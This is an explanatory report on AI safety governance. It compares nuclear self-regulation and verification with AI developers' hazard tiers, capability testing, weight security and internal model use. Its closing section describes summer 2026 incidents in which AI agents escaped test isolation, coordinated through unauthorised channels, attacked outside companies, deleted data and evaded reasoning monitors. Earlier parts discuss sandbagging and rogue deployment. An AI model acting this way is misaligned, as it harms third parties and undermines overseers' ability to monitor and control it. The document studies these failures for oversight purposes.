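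A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny criticised both the NRC and the industry, and urged the industry to set its own standards of excellence. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff on loan from other utilities. The team watches the plant operate for around two weeks, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

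INPO keeps the ratings from the public but tells the utilities' chief executives, who meet privately each year, so an executive whose plant has done badly has to face the others. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by the utilities, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

Joseph Rees, a political scientist, studied INPO from the inside for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). He argued that it had turned isolated utilities into a community with shared standards. The title refers to the utilities' dependence on one another, since a serious accident at the worst plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. If the damage exceeded that plant's own liability insurance, federal law would also require the owners of all the other reactors to contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor.

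Peer pressure still failed at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that INPO had criticised for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control-room operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then told the company's board that its recovery plan did not address management's failings, and the company's two most senior executives left. INPO had identified the problem first, but it secured the changes it wanted only after the NRC had closed the plant. Rees likewise concluded that INPO's influence depended on a regulator's backing.

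#### Did it work?

After INPO's arrival, US plants' output rose from less than 60% of the maximum possible in 1980 to around 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became far less frequent. It is hard to know how much INPO contributed. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) linked a 10% improvement in operating performance to the deregulation of electricity markets and the sale of plants to specialist companies. Output is also a more direct measure of reliability than of safety.

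No US power reactor has melted down since 1979, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each of roughly 100 reactors had a 1 in 5,000 chance of a meltdown every year, there would still be about a 40% chance of seeing none in the more than 45 years they have run.

The industry also had a serious near miss in March 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure coolant. INPO's visits had not prevented this. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until February 2002. The agency's inspector general found that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's financial losses.

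INPO probably did improve safety, given the detailed changes in training and management that Rees describes. But its record supports self-policing as an addition to a regulator, and is little evidence of how self-policing would work alone. INPO also had unusual advantages. A few dozen utilities ran all the plants, so their chief executives could meet in one room. An accident at any plant could hurt every utility, and the NRC could close a plant that ignored its peers.

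For most of INPO's early years, the utilities also had local monopolies and little reason to hide good practice from one another. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar safety body for offshore drilling, but recognised that oil companies were more varied and would worry about revealing commercial secrets. Frontier AI developers are few, but they compete directly, as oil companies do.

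INPO keeps its plant ratings confidential, which encourages staff to be candid about mistakes but also means that people who live near a plant cannot find out that it has a poor rating. An advocacy group sued to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could keep them confidential because INPO had provided them voluntarily.

#### A weaker regulator

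Critics also say the NRC is too close to the companies it regulates, a problem known as regulatory capture. A staff member of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues in the blog post *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* that the NRC tightened security after the 2001 attacks and then undid some of the improvements under industry pressure.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticised the NRC's decision in April 2026 to phase out the mock attacks it ran at every operating power reactor every three years. In June, NRC (2026) proposed replacing detailed security requirements with "performance-based" ones, which specify the result and give companies more choice about how to achieve it. The proposal was still a draft when the agency held a public meeting on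 it in July (Nuclear News, *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules*, 2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) said the proposal's aim was to save reactor owners money. Performance-based rules can be as strict as detailed ones, but only if someone independent tests the performance, so ending the NRC's own mock attacks makes the change riskier.

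The government is also moving some decisions back to agencies that promote or use nuclear technology. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide reactor licences within 18 months. Another order let the energy and defence departments authorise some reactors on federal land without a direct role for the NRC (NBC Los Angeles, *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*). A June 2026 proposal would exempt non-commercial pilot fuel lines from NRC licensing if DOE had authorised them (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Licensing Rewrite for Advanced Nuclear Fuel Infrastructure*).

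The NRC has also finalised a rule that lets companies support their licence applications with data from the two departments' reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that objectors feared this would bypass independent civilian oversight, especially where the data are classified. The NRC replied that it would still do its own reviews. It may struggle to do them well, since one of its commissioners has told Congress that it lost its most experienced staff.

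### Outside verification between states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether governments are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors verify the declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. Each country remains responsible for preventing theft.

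The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", its estimate of how much material a country would need for one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Both figures are several times the amounts at which US rules require Category I security. Some critics consider the IAEA's figures too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

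Checking declared material does not reveal a hidden programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but only in countries that accept it. The five nuclear-armed states that the treaty recognises choose which of their civilian facilities to open to inspection.

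The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot force a country to comply. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in December 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and the agency could no longer verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium.

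## Sorting AI models into hazard tiers

Developers have to judge how dangerous an AI model is from test results, because no instrument measures the danger directly. Scientists make the same kind of judgement when they choose a biosafety level.

### From a threat scenario to a decision

The developer starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might use the model to do what. In biology, the usual scenario is a person or small group with little scientific training trying to make a known pathogen. The developer then sets a capability threshold at the point where the model would make that scenario much more likely. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the policies of six developers and finds near agreement on one threshold. A model crosses it if it significantly helps people with limited expertise obtain, produce or use a biological weapon, compared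 with the other resources they have.

Next the developer tests the model, usually in a version without its safeguards, because refusals hide much of what the model can do and a jailbreak could get past them. Some tests are sets of written questions. In others, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, or novices attempt a task with and without the model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing separately for each obstacle that a weapon-maker would face, from forming a plausible plan and acquiring materials to troubleshooting the work and releasing the weapon. A model might be very good at planning but little help with the other steps.

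Experts then weigh the results together, because one test rarely determines a model's tier. The Forum acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and advises the company's leaders on whether to release the model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision.

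A capability threshold leaves out much of what determines the actual harm, such as how many groups try to cause it. Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 3%. The model adds 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 expected attacks a year. If only two groups try, the same model adds 0.04, a tenth as many.

In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should base tiers on estimates of likelihood and severity wherever they can, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. They consider cyberattack a promising place to start. Organisations already report incidents, and AI will probably enable small attacks on weak systems before large attacks on strong ones, so early incidents would supply data for the estimates. For an AI system that escapes human control, the possible outcomes vary too much for a useful estimate,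 so they would instead describe harmful scenarios and put a model in a higher tier as more of a scenario became possible.

They also point out that developers know their models but often know little about would-be attackers. They suggest that government AI safety institutes supply information about attackers.

### How the developers' schemes compare

Anthropic's 2023 AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were the closest to the laboratory system. ASL-2 covered the company's models at the time. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, and that it has since abandoned this pledge.

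Anthropic loosened its levels over time. In October 2024 it stopped using "ASL" for models and kept the term only for sets of safeguards, so that it could match safeguards to particular abilities. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model with ASL-2 safeguards if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds, and otherwise needed ASL-3 safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new level in advance, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

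Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic kept the AI Safety Level (ASL) names for safeguards it already uses, but replaced the list of controls that more capable models would need with a description of the argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk. This is more flexible, but harder for outsiders to check than a list of controls.

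Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 when it assesses models. The third covers AI systems that could sabotage important work, and the fourth covers automated research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. At CB-2, it plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, and it recommends that the industry adopt protections that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat.

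OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could create new ways.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below them. *BioTIER* reports that Google placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold, and Google applied precautionary safeguards to both models.

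The table compares how the three developers treat biological weapons. The wording for OpenAI and Google DeepMind dates from spring 2025.

| Scheme | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | ASL-3: the model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse over search engines or textbooks | ASL-4: not yet defined | The safeguards listed for that level |
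| Anthropic, July 2026 | CB-1: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | CB-2: the model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon | CB-1: safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. CB-2: the same protection across more uses |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Critical: the model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can complete the whole process with tools and no human | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
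| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Critical capability level: the model significantly helps an actor with few resources, greatly increasing their ability to cause mass casualties | One level only | An assessment of the risk and suitable safeguards |

The labels mean different things at different companies. Under the 2025 policies that the Frontier Model Forum compared, a model that let people with little skill make a known biological weapon would be rated Critical at Microsoft but only High at OpenAI. OpenAI measured a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 as its baseline. Every company required the help to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but none set a numerical threshold.

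The companies also disagree about which abilities need a threshold. OpenAI has two for cyberattack, while Anthropic's current policy has none. Anthropic can still restrict a model that is good at hacking, but outside its threshold system. The US government has had a separate, classified cyber threshold since June 2026.

A common scale would need a common measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in late November 2026, proposes perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next in a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

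perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight words. A lower score is better. (Real models predict pieces of words, so a fair comparison has to correct for how each model divides up the text.)

Like the formula for plutonium, perplexity is a calculation that outsiders could repeat if they had access to the model. But it measures general ability, which OpenAI likens to a model's IQ. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in how much they help with a cyberattack, and the score doesn't reflect the tools that a model can use. Developers might use perplexity to decide when to check for dangerous capabilities, but they would still need specific tests to find them.

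### Two decisions: Astra and Opus 5.5

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, which had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. The company had reached it only the night before.

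On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the same day that the company was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had also introduced monitoring that added about 20% to its computing costs.

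On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that reaching this threshold means the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Someone still has to judge how many systems count as "many" and which are well protected.

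The decision took 25 days from the first announcement. OpenAI warned people before it had proof that Astra was dangerous. This makes sense because it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A few confirmed successes can establish that a model can break into protected systems, but if it fails a few times, the testers may only have used the wrong tools or stopped too soon.

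Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2 for biological and chemical weapons.

At CB-1, a model can significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make or obtain a dangerous weapon of a known kind and use it. Such a model needs at least the ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs for dangerous content, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find jailbreaks and has security controls against theft of the weights.

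CB-2 is much harder to reach. The model must enable a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, to carry out every step from designing a novel weapon to spreading it. The team must be one that would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must also be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

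The gap between a model that helps a science graduate and one that replaces a leading weapons scientist is wide, so successive models can become considerably more dangerous without changing tier. According to *BioTIER*, Anthropic had also applied ASL-3-equivalent safeguards to the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and judged it to be below CB-2.

Anthropic also revised the upper threshold in May 2026, saying that the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. The 2025 version covered any model that substantially improved the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme, for instance by greatly speeding up existing processes. A model that only made a state programme much faster could have crossed the 2025 threshold without crossing the current one, so "below CB-2" in late 2026 is a weaker assurance than it may seem.

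#### A threshold crossed on a forecast

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, although it did not think its newest model had done so. The threshold is met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

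Doubling the speed means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, which multiplies the effective scale of their models by 9. A year at double speed would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. In July 2026 the company added that the overall pace must rise, so AI that only made up for a slowdown from other causes would not meet the threshold.

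In its documents for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says that it does not consider the model to have met the threshold, but that this is uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its expected future models and overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

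Acting on a forecast gives a developer time to prepare safeguards, but an outsider can't check a forecast by testing a model. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but found such conclusions increasingly hard to reach and more subjective than it would like. The company later warned investors that it might not recognise a sharp acceleration in time, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

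### How much a test can show

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempt a simulated attack on a computer network ten times. It finished the attack in three of the ten attempts, or 30%. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%, based on a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion estimated from few trials.

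A model that fails a task ten times in a row may still be able to do it. If the model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of ten straight failures is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.26. Using a one-sided 95% bound, its true success rate could therefore still be near 26%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row.

Attackers can also try more than once. Even at an 11% success rate per attempt, the bottom of the range for Mythos Preview, 20 independent attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. But a real network may have defenders who notice early attempts and respond, so success in a simulation can overstate the danger.

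#### The novice trial

Biology is harder to test because the most realistic experiment needs people and a laboratory. In a trial published in February 2026, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The tasks together imitated the main steps of producing a virus from its genetic material. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

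The trial is good evidence that the models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. About four people succeeded in one group and about five in the other. A 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. A gain of 7 points would have doubled the success rate, so the trial could not rule out an effect that a developer might well call significant.

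The novices with AI also made modestly more progress on intermediate steps. The trial used models from mid-2025, so we can't infer from it how much the far stronger models of late 2026 would help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a later critique arguing that such trials understate the risk because people exaggerate how much practical laboratory skill matters.

A developer that relied on computer-based tests would be more likely to place a model in a higher tier than one that relied on the laboratory trial. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with a language model were about four times as accurate on biological tasks as novices with only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised questions about laboratory problems, the best model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields. Both kinds of evidence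 are useful, but answering a question about a failed experiment doesn't show that someone could carry out the experiment successfully.

#### Tests that underestimate a model

A poor test can miss an ability that the model has. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. A determined user would try both. Caputo and colleagues therefore treat a capability test result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

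Anthropic's first policy tried to allow for this with a safety margin. The tests were meant to give warning before a model came within a sixfold increase in effective computing power of a dangerous ability. In 2024 the company dropped the fixed margin because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large it should be. A margin is still sensible, even though its size is a guess, because it allows for both weak testing and rapid progress.

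### Where the comparison with pathogens breaks down

A pathogen can harm people in a limited number of ways, but a general-purpose AI model has many dangerous abilities and may be much better at some than others. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for both biology and cybersecurity, according to *BioTIER*. Astra then reached Critical for cybersecurity. A single number for the whole model, like a microbe's risk group, would not show which ability led to it.

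A model's abilities can also change after its developer has tested it, when users add tools or train it further. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives the example of Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers excluded human-infecting viruses from its training data. Other researchers then trained it on 110 such viruses, and it acquired a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity.

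A laboratory that alters a microbe usually knows what it has changed, but the developer of an AI model may not know which tools customers have connected to it.

Unlike a microbe, an AI model may also notice signs of a test and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. If it did worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, its developer could put it in too low a tier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its analysis that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Repeating the test would not solve this, because the model could hold back every time.

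The company that makes a model usually decides its tier. Scientists also make the first assessment of their own work with pathogens, but they need other people's approval for riskier projects. An AI developer has a commercial reason to prefer a lower tier, because it brings fewer restrictions and an earlier release. OpenAI's decision on Astra shows that a developer may still choose the higher tier. Caputo and colleagues see how much risk to accept as a political question that governments have left to the companies by not regulating them.

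#### Tiers for abilities, users and settings

A developer can avoid some of these problems by assigning tiers to particular abilities, users and settings instead of to the whole model. Biologists similarly handle the anthrax bacterium at Level 2 for some work and Level 3 for other work.

*BioTIER* applies this idea to requests. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts, which fall into three sets:

- 249 prompts are about the few topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens. Models should refuse these for general users, and developers should keep the answers out of training data.
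- 149 prompts are about research that has legitimate uses but could also do serious harm. Models should answer these only for verified scientists.
- 144 prompts are about ordinary biology or harmless questions close to a dangerous topic. Models should always answer these.

The same model can therefore treat a student and a verified virologist differently, while still explaining to both how vaccines work. This approach depends on identifying the topic correctly, so a jailbreak that hides the topic may put a dangerous request in too low a tier.

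Safeguards can also depend on the setting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, so it relies mainly on monitoring and isolation, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. As more people use the model, OpenAI relies more on the model's trained behaviour and on controls in the surrounding software.

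Finer tiers address the objection that a model has many abilities at once, and regular retesting can account for some of the changes that tools and training bring. Neither helps when a model hides an ability or its developer misjudges the evidence.

They also don't apply to the model's weights. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities at once, so the developer has to guard the weights according to the model's most dangerous ability.

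## Protecting model weights and limiting use inside the company

Vetting customers doesn't stop someone who steals the model's weights, because they can run the model without an account. It also doesn't limit the developer's own staff or the AI agents they run. Staff and agents often use a model weeks or months before any customer can, and with fewer safeguards.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. It also defines five security levels (SLs) for judging how well a developer protects its weights, based on the strongest attacker the developer could probably stop.

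| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough limit of the attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
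| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the same agencies | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The gaps between the levels are large. A developer that has prepared for criminals at SL3 could face an attack with a thousand times the budget if it becomes the top priority of a major intelligence agency.

A developer can slow the theft of a model's weights by capping how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the cap is 1 megabyte a second, copying them all takes about 23 days, which gives the developer time to notice. The cap doesn't help if a thief can get a copy from somewhere less secure, so Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping all copies on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines,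 though the speaker expected this to become rarer.

A rival could also catch up without the weights if it learned how the developer built the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate five-level scale for protecting this know-how. Know-how is harder to protect than a file because staff remember much of it and can pass some of it on in a short conversation.

#### What developers claim to meet

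Developers are hard to place on RAND's scale from what they publish. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, first applied in May 2025, was meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target the company specifically. This made it close to SL3 but weaker against insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's scale directly and recommended that developers apply SL2 to models that reach its biological weapons threshold, but the recommendation is not evidence that Google had done so.

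Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) gives the fullest recent account. In early April, the company decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was now valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It also cut the number of accounts with permanent access to systems holding model weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

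These are sensible measures, but Anthropic does not say which RAND level they meet or name an outsider who tested them. No frontier developer appears to have published an independent audit against RAND's levels. Auditors had little to check SL5 security against until 2026, when *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of the requirements. By contrast, a nuclear site with 5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium must admit government inspectors.

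### Why the strongest models run inside first

A developer usually needs weeks or months to test and refine a new model before release. In the meantime, it has good reasons to use the model to write software, generate training data and help with research on the model's successor. The developer may also decide never to sell the model, for example because it is too dangerous, too expensive to run or too useful to competitors.

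Anthropic disclosed one such model on 14 August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, the company's strongest released model. Model 2 scored 62.8% on an internal test of research work, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the blog thezvi. Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 heavily for programming, data generation and long-running agents.

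Xataka's *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos* adds that Anthropic did not run its full set of tests on Model 2 because it did not plan to release it. The company did review the model before approving it for internal use, and found its behaviour no worse than Mythos 5's. Still, a model used to help build Anthropic's next systems got less testing than a weaker model would have had before release.

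A rule triggered by release would let a developer use a model internally before assessing its safety. Suppose a law requires a full safety assessment 30 days before a model goes on sale. A developer that starts using a model internally in March and sells it in September would not have to complete the assessment until August. If it never sold the model, it would never have to assess it.

The idea of testing before release comes from ordinary products. AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* points out that a faulty brake line is little concern to the public until the car is on the road. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models, criticised developers' safety policies for relying on testing before release. An unreleased model can still be stolen, be used by an employee to do harm, or do harm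 itself while running as an agent.

#### Fewer safeguards inside

Staff often work with a version of the model that has some safeguards switched off. There are legitimate reasons for this, since refusals interfere with testing and hinder people looking for security flaws to repair.

But developers may also leave safeguards off for longer, or for more people, than necessary. Alan Chan of GovAI, a research institute, said in a briefing that models inside the companies have not necessarily had much safety testing (reported in Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought missing safeguards might have contributed to some of the incidents of summer 2026, though he did not say which.

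People outside the permanent staff can also get this kind of access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the arrangement lasted eleven months, which works out to about 400,000 chats a day. The total shows how many requests can bypass a safeguard that the company applies to its customers, but it doesn't show that any contractor asked for help with a weapon.

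Between February and March 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also gave METR private information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* about how they used and monitored AI agents. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without humans knowing. METR did not report that they had done so.

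### How far the public is behind

METR then spent from 12 August to 29 October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It saw internal test scores, training data and figures on computing power, and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from METR's report:

- Model 2, which finished training in July
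- Model 3, which finished in August or September
- Model 4, which finished in September or October.

When METR published its report on 5 November, Anthropic had been using Model 2 for almost four months without selling it.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. One input to the estimate was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. On this index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

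An earlier Anthropic document had put the speed-up at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also on the blog thezvi, argues that someone looking only at public models could mistake the acceleration for a single jump when Mythos arrived. That may be right, but 1.7 is well within METR's margin of error, so the two figures are weak evidence of how far public models lag behind unreleased ones. The three unreleased models are more direct evidence of a gap, though they don't show its size.

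In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had reported for Mythos 5. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because staff answered quickly and because faster individuals do not speed up the whole company by the same amount. It also warned that the index might exaggerate real progress because it measures tasks whose answers are easy to check.

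Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could publish its main conclusions freely. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the cuts did make METR's work harder to check, but that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both concerns are reasonable, and the second is a safety reason for secrecy. But the public still has to trust METR's judgement, and METR could study the company only because Anthropic invited it in.

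### The containment failures of summer 2026

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that the attackers were probably its own agents, which had escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test.

In a brief independent investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them had joined the attack. Although the attack did real damage outside the company, METR concluded that it seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scoring worked.

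OpenAI acknowledged that it had intentionally left its safeguards off for the test. Gioino reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. He also reports that the agents had been passing notes to one another for months and had breached a second company. OpenAI should have been able to detect these notes long before the attack.

OpenAI then tightened its controls on internal work, added monitoring and paused some training, but in September it disclosed another escape.

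#### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to scan about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it announced that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment had left the connection open. An outside partner had built the environments, and the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards.

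In September, Anthropic described the damage in a longer assessment. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems and then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target in its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into several accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real.

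The first search had missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, and a first automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. Anthropic used Claude to review the flagged transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

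Using AI to check AI has its own risks. Some new monitors that Anthropic tried on the old incidents missed the one involving Mythos 5. These monitors read a model's written reasoning, and Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Other monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated, but it later withdrew this explanation. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task, and had been willing to cause harm to do so.

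In a simulated version of one such test, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real world.

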